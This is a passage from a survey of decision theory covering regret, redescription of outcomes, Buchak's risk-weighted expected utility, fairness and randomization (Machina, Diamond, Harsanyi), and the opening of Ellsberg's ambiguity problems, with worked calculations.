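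That defence works only if the person will actually feel regret, and on Bell's account regret comes from learning what another option would have given. Suppose a subject will learn only what their own lottery paid, and never which state occurred. If they take L1 and get nothing, they can't tell whether they missed €30 or €9. Someone who would take L2 only to avoid regret over a known miss now has less reason to do so. If they would pay just as much to avoid a miss they could never discover, they must think missing €30 is bad in itself, which is much harder to defend. The problem doesn't arise in the first Allais decision, because anyone who takes Gamble 2 and gets nothing knows what Gamble 1 would have paid.

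If regret is like a headache, though, it is part of what happens to the person, so avoiding it may not depart from expected utility theory. Bell drew this conclusion himself, treating regret as a second feature of outcomes alongside money. He thought that including it might make expected utility a more convincing guide to choice.

### "Nothing, having given up a sure million"

An outcome includes everything that matters to the chooser. For a person who cares about regret, ticket 100 therefore yields "nothing, having given up a sure million" in Gamble 2 but only "nothing" in Gamble 4. The two decisions then no longer match on tickets 90 to 100, so the sure-thing principle doesn't require the same choice in both.

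If plain nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 0.9, $5 million has 1 and nothing with regret has r, then Gamble 1 has higher expected utility than Gamble 2 when 0.9 > 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10 + 0.01r, which is true when r is below −0.1. Anyone who dreads the regret that much can choose Gambles 1 and 4 and still maximize expected utility.

Baccelli and Mongin object that this table leaves out other regrets. A person who takes Gamble 1 and draws one of tickets 90 to 99 misses the $5 million that Gamble 2 would have paid, and may regret that too. Someone who takes Gamble 4 and draws ticket 100 misses the $1 million that Gamble 3 would have paid. Once the table includes the regret in every state, the two decisions match again, and regret no longer produces the Allais pattern. Disappointment does produce the pattern, but it depends on comparing results across states, which the sure-thing principle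 doesn't allow. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither feeling can explain the choices while preserving the principle.

A defender could still include the disappointment in the description of the outcome, as in "nothing, when I had expected a million". The principle would then hold, but only because the two decisions would have nothing in common for it to apply to. Baccelli and Mongin regard that defence as trivial. They would want the principle to imply that someone who prefers Gamble 1 also prefers Gamble 4.

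*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* reports that Weber argued at length in 1998 that allowing for regret or disappointment does not remove the Allais violation. It adds that we can imagine someone who cares only about the money in outcomes and still chooses Gambles 1 and 4. This person has no regret or disappointment to include in the outcomes, so a defender of the axioms has to call the person irrational or find another reply.

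### Broome's principle for distinguishing outcomes

Some redescriptions of outcomes are plainly right. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when offered only the two smaller slices, takes the smaller. The guest is too polite to take the largest slice available. If we count taking the largest slice as part of the outcome, the guest hasn't reversed a preference.

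But the same method can make any preferences look consistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If we distinguish "cocoa when I could have had tea" from "cocoa when I could have had coffee", and do the same for the other drinks, the preferences no longer form a circle. Howard Raiffa, who described the regret version of this method in 1968 without endorsing it, complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on how theorists interpret outcomes, expected utility theory is empty both as a description of choice and as a standard for it.

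John Broome proposed that a theorist may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out redescribing the tea drinker's outcomes, since it's hard to see why having turned down tea should make cocoa better. It allows the regret version of the Allais table when regret is a real and unpleasant feeling, because it is rational to prefer winning nothing without a bad feeling to winning nothing with one. If someone merely dislikes having turned down a sure million, without feeling bad about it, we can't apply the principle until we know whether that dislike is rational, and followers of Allais and Savage are likely to disagree about that as much as before.

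James Dreier also raised the difficulty that someone who doesn't fear regret might make the same choices as someone who does, and in that case the violation is real. One remedy is to distinguish outcomes only where the agent prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the proposed principles, but they doubt that it is easy to apply. A person who says "I would have regretted Gamble 2" hasn't thereby agreed to any particular way of filling in the table.

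Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* (2022), rejects every such limit. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and pays to get it. Under Broome's principle their utility function can't represent this preference, so they seem to pay for nothing. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that they choose correctly given what they want, but that their desire is irrational. He accepts that any behaviour then fits expected utility theory, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. He thinks much of the dispute is verbal, since economists want a theory of utility over goods that predicts what people will buy, while philosophers want a general account of how goals and beliefs bear on action.

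### Pettigrew's redescription of Buchak's theory

Redescription can follow rules. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person may give extra weight to an act's worse outcomes. If a coin bet has outcomes with utilities of 100 and 0, someone who gives the better outcome a weight of ¼ instead of ½ values the bet at 25. Pettigrew leaves the probability at ½ and redescribes the better outcome as "100 as a result of this bet", with a utility of 50. The expected utility is then ½ × 50 + ½ × 0, which is also 25.

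Each utility now belongs to an outcome paired with the act that led to it. If these utilities could take any values, almost any preferences would count as maximizing expected utility. But Pettigrew, who set out the method in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), allows only adjustments that follow from a single attitude to risk. His version therefore permits exactly the preferences that Buchak's theory permits.

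Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, concedes that Pettigrew's method avoids the emptiness problem, but objects that the new utilities make no sense as a measure of what the person wants. In one example, an act's four possible outcomes have ordinary utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6. Pettigrew's method turns these into 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, which gives the best outcome the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from each ordinary utility should make no difference, because the zero point is arbitrary. But the new utilities then become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst outcome has the lowest utility instead. Buchak concludes that the new utilities mix up how much the person wants an outcome with how they feel about risk.

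Pettigrew replies to the related complaint that utility should attach only to ends, not to the acts that bring them about. Following Bernard Williams, he observes that a person may reasonably think a death worse if they caused it. This shows that acts can affect the value of an outcome, but not that the shifting order of the adjusted values means anything. The method works mathematically, and the person it describes still makes the choices Buchak's theory allows, including Gambles 1 and 4.

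### Convergence by redescription

If theorists may distinguish outcomes however they like, everyone already maximizes expected utility before reflecting. No experiment can then refute the claim that reflection moves people toward the axioms, because the claim fits both the people who change their choices after hearing Savage's argument and those who don't. The claim that people ought to obey the axioms is equally immune to challenge, because nobody can violate them.

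Either claim has content only if we settle in advance how to describe the outcomes. If outcomes are sums of money, anyone who understands the sure-thing principle and still keeps to Gambles 1 and 4 is a counterexample to the first claim. With Broome's principle, we can't count that person for or against it until we know why they keep to their choices and whether the reason is a good one. Pettigrew's method lets us call them an expected utility maximizer, but it predicts no choice that Buchak's theory doesn't. Similarly, a forecast that some agent will come to maximize expected utility as it grows more intelligent is compatible with anything the agent might do, unless the forecaster specifies what the agent's outcomes are.

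## Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory can treat outcomes as plain sums of money but changes how an agent combines them. Pettigrew's method imitates this theory by redescribing the outcomes. In Buchak's theory, the agent has a risk function as well as probabilities and utilities. This function determines how much weight the agent gives to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. With a suitable risk function, someone who feels neither regret nor disappointment can still choose Gambles 1 and 4.

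### From the worst outcome upward

One way to calculate expected utility starts from the worst outcome. The agent is sure to do at least that well, so its utility counts in full. We then add the improvement from the worst outcome to the next one up, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that next outcome, and continue to the best. If a gamble has outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the sum is

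u(x₁) + (p₂ + p₃) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + p₃ · [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

Multiplying out gives (1 − p₂ − p₃)u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + p₃u(x₃). Since 1 − p₂ − p₃ equals p₁, this is ordinary expected utility.

Buchak applies the risk function r to each probability of doing at least so well. If Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, then

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n.

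The function r has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², Buchak's usual example, a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability, and the agent is risk-averse. The function r(p) = √p, an example in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), has the opposite effect.

In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's 2013 book of the same name, Ahmed applies the formula to an even chance of winning or losing $1. If every dollar matters equally to the agent and r(p) = p², the bet is worth −1 + ¼ × 2, or −50 cents, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Reducing the loss by 67 cents would make the bet acceptable, but the winnings would have to rise by $2 to have the same effect.

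With this risk function, a gamble's risk-weighted value is the average utility of the worse result when the gamble is played twice independently. This is because the chance that both results are at least as good as xᵢ is Pᵢ².

For the Allais gambles, let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2.

| | Calculation with r(p) = p² | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
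| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

The agent chooses Gambles 1 and 4. In Gamble 2, ticket 100 is the only ticket that pays nothing, and it gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, about twice its probability. The ten tickets that pay $5 million together get a weight of only 0.01. In Gamble 4, ticket 100 is one of 90 that pay nothing, and avoiding it matters much less. With this risk function, the Allais choices follow whenever $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million.

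The economist John Quiggin had already published a formula of this kind in 1982, for gambles with known probabilities. Such theories are now called rank-dependent because an outcome's weight depends on its rank in the gamble as well as its probability. Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, uses similar weights but treats gains and losses differently. Most of these theories aim to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak's is about how they may rationally choose. Hers also covers an agent's own probabilities. *Risk and Rationality* (Briggs 2015), another review of the book, explains that Buchak proved a representation theorem in which preferences that satisfy her axioms fix a single probability function and a single risk function, along with utilities on the usual arbitrary scale.

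### Whether rationality requires the average

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that decision theory, as an account of how to take the means to one's ends, has left out a judgment that every agent has to make. An agent must decide how much they want each end and how likely each act is to achieve it, but these judgments don't settle whether to take a guarantee of something fairly good or a chance of something much better. Two people can want money equally and agree about all the probabilities, yet disagree about whether safe bets or long shots are the better way to pursue it. Expected utility theory requires everyone to value an act by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, but Buchak holds that nothing in the idea of taking means to ends singles out this rule.

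The theory therefore separates the two sources of caution that expected utility theory merges in the case of the coffee drinkers. Like the drinker who would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, Buchak's character Bob would value a second $50 as much as the first, but he prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. His utility function is a straight line, and his caution comes from a risk function with r(½) below ½.

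Pettigrew defends the average by judging the value an agent assigns to an act by how close it comes to the utility the act turns out to have. Consider a bet that pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, another that pays 100 if it lands tails, and a sure 50. An expected utility maximizer values all three at 50. An agent with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and the sure option at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected utility maximizer and 6,250 for the other agent. Buchak replies that a cautious agent has no reason to count all errors equally, and that the value of an act is meant to rank it as a means, not to forecast its result. The reply works, because anyone who cares more about worse outcomes can reject the measure of error. It doesn't show that caring more about them is right, but Buchak claims only that it is permissible.

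The theory lets agents choose their own risk function, but they must use the same one for every decision. Armendt questions this condition in *On Risk and Rationality*. In one gamble, an agent might gain or lose 10 units of utility. In another with the same odds, the agent might gain or lose a billion, where the loss is something like a slow death by torture. The theory requires equal caution in both, and it isn't obvious why somebody who is more cautious about torture would be irrational. Armendt compares the rule to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, provided they do it the same way on every road.

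### Rabin's calibration result

Rabin's theorem about small bets is one of the main reasons for wanting a second source of caution. An expected utility maximizer who always refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin toss must also refuse to risk $1,000 for any prize, because the total utility of all the money they could win is limited. Likewise, one who always refuses to risk $1,000 to win $1,050 must refuse to risk $20,000 for any prize.

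The problem arises even if a person is cautious only below a certain level of wealth. In another of Rabin's cases, which Buchak cites, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000. If they have $340,000, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

A risk function avoids these results. Suppose Bob's utility is linear in money and r(½) is 0.47. An even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 is worth −100 + 0.47 × 210, or −$1.30, so he refuses it however rich he is. But he is no more cautious about large bets than small ones, so he accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,200, which is worth −1,000 + 0.47 × 2,200, or $34.

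Armendt points out that the theorem is less of a threat to an account of one person at one time. It assumes that the person now prefers to refuse the small bet across a wide range of hypothetical fortunes. Armendt might turn down the $100 bet today but would take it if $100,000 richer. The theorem also doesn't favour Buchak's theory over others that deny curved utility is the whole explanation. Rabin suspected that part of the explanation is loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

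### When the prizes are gambles too

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) describes and answers a problem that Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have raised for the Allais calculation. Money isn't valuable for its own sake. Someone who wins a million dollars might buy a house and make a lifelong friend next door, or find lead in the soil. So even the "sure" million is a gamble over how the rest of the winner's life might go.

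An expected utility maximizer can ignore this complication by giving the million the average utility of those lives. Buchak's agent can't, because the weight of each possible life depends on its rank among all the lives the gamble could lead to. The theory therefore has to be applied to final outcomes, not to dollars as in the table above. Savage called this the "grand world" problem.

Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the old utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.2 and r(p) = p², Gamble 1 is worth about 0.887 and Gamble 2 about 0.900, so the agent no longer takes the sure million. With this r, a gamble is worth the average utility of the worse result from two independent plays. The worse of two lives drawn from one curve is on average 0.113 below its centre, and Gamble 1 loses that full amount. Two plays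 of Gamble 2 bring different prizes about a fifth of the time. The worse result is then almost always the one with the smaller prize, so the spread hardly matters in those cases, and Gamble 2 loses only about 0.09. Gamble 4 still beats Gamble 3, so the agent makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer with those utilities.

With that spread, no risk function of the form pˣ restores the Allais choices. If the standard deviation is 0.1, values of x from 2.05 to about 2.9 restore them, but that standard deviation implies a less than one in a trillion chance that life with the extra million turns out worse than life without it, which is absurdly optimistic.

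Buchak's first answer is to lower the utility of $5 million to 1.3 and skew the curves, so that life with a million is usually very good but has a long tail of worse possibilities, while life without it has a long tail of better ones. The Allais choices then return with r(p) = p², and life with the million has a 0.3% chance of falling below a utility of 0.5. This helps less than it seems to, because the spread of 0.17 that Buchak reports is a scale parameter, and skewing a bell curve also narrows it. The actual standard deviation is about 0.106, hardly more than the 0.1 that looked too small. The chance that life with the million is no better than the average life without it is still only about three in ten million.

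The other answer is that people asked about Allais's gambles take the prizes at face value, as we expect people to in thought experiments. They describe the million as riskless, and experimenters have found similar choices when the prizes are grades or states of health. Buchak argues that if the prizes really are final, the usual reasoning for the Allais choices is sound and the theory captures it. If the prizes aren't final, people are misapplying that reasoning.

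That protects the theory as an account of an idealized problem, but it gives up much of the original aim of defending ordinary cautious people. Someone offered real money faces an uncertain future whichever gamble they take. To defend their choice of Gambles 1 and 4, Buchak needs a believable description of that uncertainty under which the theory recommends both.

### Joyce's two bookmakers

The philosopher James M. Joyce doubts that the Allais choices call for a new theory. He attributes them to loss aversion and a tendency to let the wording of a problem determine what counts as a loss. With a sure million on offer, winning nothing feels like losing a million. Buchak agrees that this would be irrational and that it probably explains some people's choices. She cites a small study by Oliver (2003) that used health outcomes and asked participants for their reasons. Of seven people who made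 the Allais choices and explained both, two gave reasons that fit her theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mixture.

Joyce's other objection concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that make someone take a sure loss or miss a sure gain. His example is Jacob, whose utility is linear in money and whose risk function is p². One bookmaker offers to sell Jacob, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. A second offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Taking both offers would earn Jacob 40 cents for certain.

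Both offers look bad to him when he considers them separately. The bet is worth 0.3² dollars to him, or 9 cents, so he won't pay 10 cents for it. If he sells the bet without owning it, he will lose either $1 or nothing, which he values at −1 + 0.7² dollars, or −51 cents, so he won't accept 50 cents for it. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would value the bet at 30 cents whether buying or selling, so would take both offers.

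Buchak replies that Jacob shouldn't consider the two offers separately. If he knows that both are coming, the best of his four possible plans is to accept both, and he can buy the first bet as the first step of that plan. Once he owns the bet, selling it rids him of a risk, and he would do so for as little as 9 cents, so he needs no special resolve to complete the plan. If Jacob doesn't know about the second bookmaker, he may refuse both offers and miss the 40 cents. But he never knowingly turns down a sure gain, because he doesn't know about it before the first offer and can no longer get it after refusing.

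Joyce also objected that refusing the first bet should not lower Jacob's price for the second. Buchak accepts this, and her reply doesn't depend on such a change. But her reply does require giving up the idea that a bet has one price regardless of what else a person owns or expects to be offered. That is unsurprising for someone who cares about the whole gamble, but it makes decisions harder, since Jacob has to consider the other bets to price any one of them.

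### A lifetime of gambles

The oldest argument for maximizing the average appeals to the long run. If someone takes many independent gambles of similar size, the average result will probably be close to the expected one, so always choosing the option with the highest average will very likely do best. This argument alone doesn't tell someone what to do when they face a choice only once, but Thoma has turned it into an objection to Buchak's theory.

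The argument begins with a case that seems to favour the theory. Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets, which would pay $5,000 on average with less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer can't have both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred bets.

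Thoma (2019) shows in *Risk aversion and the long run* that Buchak's theory allows them. With linear utility and r(p) = p², one bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 300, or −$25. Two bets together are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9.38, so the colleague would accept any package of three or more. The package of a hundred is worth $4,004.56. As the number of bets grows, the value per bet approaches the average of $50, because good and bad luck increasingly cancel out.

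But people face risks like the single bet throughout their lives. Thoma gives the example of a commuter who can cycle and arrive on time, or take a train that may be early or late. If the utilities match those of Samuelson's bet, the commuter should cycle when planning two days together but take the train when planning three, even though the journeys themselves are the same.

Thoma's conclusion follows if we add two assumptions. The first is that agents adopt the best plan at the start and carry it out. This policy is called resolute choice, and several critics of expected utility theory recommend it. The second is that agents should try to choose as they would if they considered every relevant decision, including future ones. An agent who does both will treat small gambles much as an expected utility maximizer does. Samuelson's colleague should then accept the single bet, and Bob loses his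 reason for refusing the $110 bet in Rabin's example if he expects many more like it.

Someone who rejects either assumption can remain cautious. But *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* argues that if agents may group their decisions as they like, the same risk function permits accepting all, some or none of the bets. The function then gives little guidance and no longer describes a steady trait such as prudence. Buchak cannot easily reject the second assumption, because her answer to Joyce relies on Jacob taking a future offer into account.

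If Thoma is right, a cautious person could come to behave almost like an expected utility maximizer just by reflecting on how many small gambles they face, without changing their attitude to risk. The argument is less secure for varied gambles than for repeated ones, and Thoma calls its extension to a whole life partly speculative. It also requires the risks to be reasonably independent and none of them to dominate the rest. A choice between a sure million and a chance of five million is far larger than most people's other gambles and unlikely to recur, so many small bets do little to offset it.

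## Fairness and the preference for a coin toss

The Allais choices concern prizes for the chooser, but the independence axiom also conflicts with a common preference about how to treat other people. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her daughter and son. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either one. The economist Mark Machina used this example in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989).

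Write D for "the daughter gets the treat" and S for "the son gets the treat". The mother is indifferent, so D ∼ S, and by independence she should stay indifferent when we mix each with an even chance of S:

½D + ½S ∼ ½S + ½S = S.

The toss should therefore be exactly as good as giving the treat to the son, but the mother thinks it is better.

The conflict also appears if we list who gets the treat in each state.

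| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to the daughter | Daughter | Daughter |
| Give it to the son | Son | Son |
| Toss a coin | Daughter | Son |

The mother is indifferent between all the entries in each column. Her preference for the toss therefore violates State Dominance, the principle that two options are equally good if their results are equally good in every state. The Allais choices don't violate this principle, and Buchak's theory implies it. If each result has utility u, the toss is worth u + r(½)(u − u), which equals u for any risk function r. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) point out in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, someone who uses Buchak's rule to rank ways of distributing a good can't prefer the toss unless the results include more than who gets the good.

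### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from decision theory. He assumed that each person's preferences over social lotteries obey expected utility theory and that society's preferences do too. He also assumed that society prefers one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

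W = α₁EU₁ + α₂EU₂ + … + αₙEUₙ, where every weight α is positive.

The theorem covers lotteries with known odds, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it doesn't extend to uncertainty in the ordinary sense.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this formula assigns no value to the fairness of a lottery. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates the objection with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it.

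| | Give it to patient 1 | Give it to patient 2 | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1's expected utility | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Patient 2's expected utility | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a "fair shake". He was willing to accept the sure-thing principle for an individual's choices but not for society's, since society also has an interest in how it reaches a decision.

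Larry Epstein and Segal gave an example of a theory built on that division. The patients in their model still maximize expected utility and care only about themselves, but society obeys a weaker axiom than independence. When society is indifferent between two policies and uses a biased coin to pick one, the axiom requires only that it also be indifferent about which policy goes with which side. One formula their theory allows is W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the patients' expected utilities. If a patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, giving the kidney to either patient outright gives W = 1, and a fair toss gives W = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25.

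### Fair chances and fair results

Harsanyi replied that a lottery doesn't make the allocation equal, because one patient still gets the kidney and the other gets nothing. That is true, but Diamond was concerned with what economists call ex ante fairness, which depends on each person's chances before the draw, rather than ex post fairness, which depends on what each person ends up with.

The two differ if the mother has another option, in which both children get a treat on heads and neither gets one on tails.

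| | Children's chances | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Give one treat to the daughter | 1 and 0 | Unequal |
| Toss a coin for one treat | ½ and ½ | Unequal |
| Toss a coin for two treats or none | ½ and ½ | Equal |

All three options give out one treat on average, so Harsanyi's sum is the same for each. Someone who cares only about equal chances prefers either toss to the gift and is indifferent between the tosses, while someone who cares only about equal results prefers the last option and is indifferent between the other two. Machina's mother must therefore care about the chances. If she valued each result without regard to the chances that led to it, and then averaged those values, she could never prefer the toss for one treat.

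### The request for another toss

Suppose the coin lands heads and the daughter wins. The son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and that she is now about to give his sister the treat. He argues that, by her own preferences, she should toss again.

The son has misdescribed her preference. She preferred a toss to handing the treat to one child while the other had no chance of it, and he has now had his chance. Bradley and Stefánsson add in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that another toss would make the overall chances unequal. If the mother tosses again only when the son loses, he wins with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and his sister with probability ¼. They also think it plausible that the treat belongs to the daughter once she has won it, so her brother has no claim to it.

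The mother could restore equal chances by promising another toss to whichever child loses. But then the first toss decides nothing, and the next loser can repeat the son's argument. If she always gives in, neither child ever gets the treat. Some toss has to be final, and a later one would be no fairer than the first.

Her refusal does make her choice depend on the past, as Machina's general view allows, since it holds that a risk already borne still counts. *Why you must maximize expected utility* objects to this kind of dependence, arguing that if someone wants to save as many lives as possible, their choice at 12:01 shouldn't depend on whether they could have decided differently at 11:59. That is right when the aim concerns only results. But the mother also wants to treat her children fairly, and whether she has done so depends partly on what she did earlier.

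Harsanyi also observed that nobody has to follow the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a harder case, in which following it means giving a smaller treat. In a version with the mother, she has three children and can either give the eldest the whole treat or toss a coin between the younger two and lose a crumb in the process. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed, however, giving the eldest the whole treat looks slightly better than giving the winner a smaller one. If she expects to change her mind then, she has no reason to toss.

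Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the toss benefited both younger children by giving them a chance, and that ignoring the result would destroy this benefit. This seems right, because a child whose mother was always going to overrule the coin never had a chance. The mother also has a reason to avoid finding out how the coin landed before she has decided which child wins on heads, even though some theorists treat avoiding free information as a sign of irrationality. Knowing the result would only prevent her from using that toss to be fair.

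Real people often change their choice. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) found that subjects most commonly picked the option that was fair ex ante when they chose beforehand, and switched to the one that was fair ex post when they chose afterwards. The experimenters tested whether this was a lapse by examining how subjects planned ahead and whether they wanted to commit themselves. The most common attitude was a stable preference for applying simple fairness rules. Many people therefore seem to apply their rule afresh at each stage. That doesn't undermine the mother's reasons for refusing another toss, but it suggests that many people who like fair lotteries don't share her view of what a past chance is worth.

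### Three responses to the mother's preference

Someone who agrees with Harsanyi can call the preference a mistake and still accept that tossing a coin is often useful. It can prevent a quarrel, protect the mother from a suspicion of favouritism, or spare her a painful decision. An expected utility maximizer can count all of these as part of the results. To see whether she has any other reason to toss the coin, suppose she does it in secret and nobody will ever know how she decided. If she still prefers the toss, a critic can say she is attached to a procedure that does nobody any good. Many people would answer that a child can be treated unfairly without finding out.

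Broome reconciles the preference with expected utility theory by redescribing the outcomes. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair draw" differs from "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her". The toss then has the better result in both states, so by State Dominance it is preferable. The redescription passes Broome's own test for distinguishing outcomes, since it is rational to prefer that people be treated fairly. But it creates a technical problem, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including impossible ones, such as a lottery in which the daughter is certain to get the treat after a draw that gave her an even chance.

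One can also hold, as Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) do in *How Valuable are Chances?*, that chances have value in themselves. In their example, Bob's father plans to give a watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch but is outraged at being passed over, and he is satisfied when his father tosses a coin for it instead. Bob can't value the chance as a means to getting a watch he doesn't want. Nor is the chance a means to fair treatment, since having it is part of being treated fairly.

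They call the assumption that Bob rejects Chance Neutrality. It means that once we know what happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. To show what depends on it, they use a version of decision theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of a lottery L with possible results A₁, A₂ and so on is

V(L) = Σ V(L and Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ given L).

If the agent's beliefs match the known chances, P(Aᵢ given L) is the chance of Aᵢ. If Chance Neutrality also holds, V(L and Aᵢ) equals V(Aᵢ), and the lottery is worth the average value of its results. The mother can reject that conclusion because she thinks the daughter's getting the treat is better if it followed an even chance than if it was certain.

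Preferring the coin toss violates independence if the outcomes specify only who gets the treat. But Stefánsson and Bradley argue against Chance Neutrality, not independence, and they describe their method as a principled form of redescription. They include the chances in the outcomes, and their agent still averages over those outcomes. They therefore disagree with Broome mostly about whether people value only fairness or chances more generally.

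If chances are goods, the mother may have two reasons to toss. She may want to divide the chances equally, whatever their total value, or a 50% chance of the treat may be worth more than half as much to each child as the treat itself. If each chance is worth 0.6 of a treat, the toss produces 1.2 in total, while giving the treat to one child outright produces 1. But if the children value chances by Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², each chance is worth ¼ and the toss produces ½. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the mother can still prefer to toss in that case, but only if she is more averse to inequality between the children than they are to risk.

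The appeal to total value implies that a biased coin may be better than a fair one if extra chances lose value faster for one child than for the other. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this, but most people who want to toss a coin would think a biased coin unfair. Their preference seems to rest on the children's equal claims, which the appeal to equal chances captures better.

### Whether the concession extends to the Allais choices

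Even many defenders of expected utility accept the mother's preference for a coin toss, because they can identify whom it treats fairly. The children have equal claims to the treat, and if she hands it to one without a toss, she does nothing to recognize the other's claim. Defenders can either count this unfairness as part of the outcome, as Broome does, or follow Diamond and apply the independence axiom only to individuals choosing for themselves.

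Neither move commits them to accepting the Allais choices. Choosing Gamble 2 doesn't neglect anyone's claim, and nobody is wronged if ticket 100 pays nothing. Fairness gives people no reason to randomize between equally good options when only their own interests are at stake, though some people like to do so, and *Deliberately Stochastic* cites experimental support for such preferences. The two departures are also logically independent. Buchak's rule allows the Allais choices but forbids the mother's preference if the outcomes list only who gets the treat. Epstein and Segal's theory allows her preference while requiring each individual to obey independence.

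The mother's preference and Allais preferences seem to require different attitudes to chances, even though a general appeal to the value of chances would connect them. The mother's preference makes sense if a half chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, so that further increases in the chance add less. On that pattern alone, going from a 99% to a 100% chance of a million dollars should add little, whereas people with Allais preferences give up a lot for it. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory can accommodate both by letting the value of extra chances fall over one range and rise over another. But a reason to value the first 50% highly does not also justify valuing the last 1% highly.

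The cases also differ once part of the uncertainty is over. The mother has a reason to honour a toss that has already happened. Someone who learns that one of tickets 90 to 100 has been drawn faces the same choice in both Allais decisions. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a person who wants to avoid risk or regret should now take the sure million in both, whatever the other tickets would have paid. They consider the Allais choices permissible too, but defend them by arguing that it matters whether a person chooses before or after learning which tickets have been ruled out.

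Defenders of the sure-thing principle do lose one argument against Allais if they accept the toss. They can no longer simply claim that what would have happened in another state can't affect how good a result is, because the son's chance on tails affects how good it is that his sister wins on heads. They need to explain why fairness can create such a connection and security can't. One explanation is that fairness involves the claims of other people, but someone who values certainty for its own sake will want a further argument against doing so.

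## Ambiguity aversion and the Ellsberg urns

People who make the Allais choices and the mother who tosses a coin all know the odds. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, a 1961 paper by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, describes two problems in which people know only some of the odds. Many people's choices in these problems are inconsistent with any single assignment of probabilities.

One problem uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn holds 50 of each colour, but the chooser has no idea how many of each are in the unknown urn. The chooser bets on a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the known urn whether they have to bet on red or black.

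If people prefer the bet they think more likely to win, these choices imply that they give red and black each less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. But the two chances must add up to 100%, because the urn contains no other colours.

The other problem uses only one urn. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve's *How much ambiguity aversion?* (2012) describes a version with 10 red balls and 20 others, each either black or white.

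| Bet | Red | Black | White | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 | ⅓ |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and ⅔ |
| Against red | $0 | $100 | $100 | ⅔ |
| Against black | $100 | $0 | $100 | between ⅓ and 1 |

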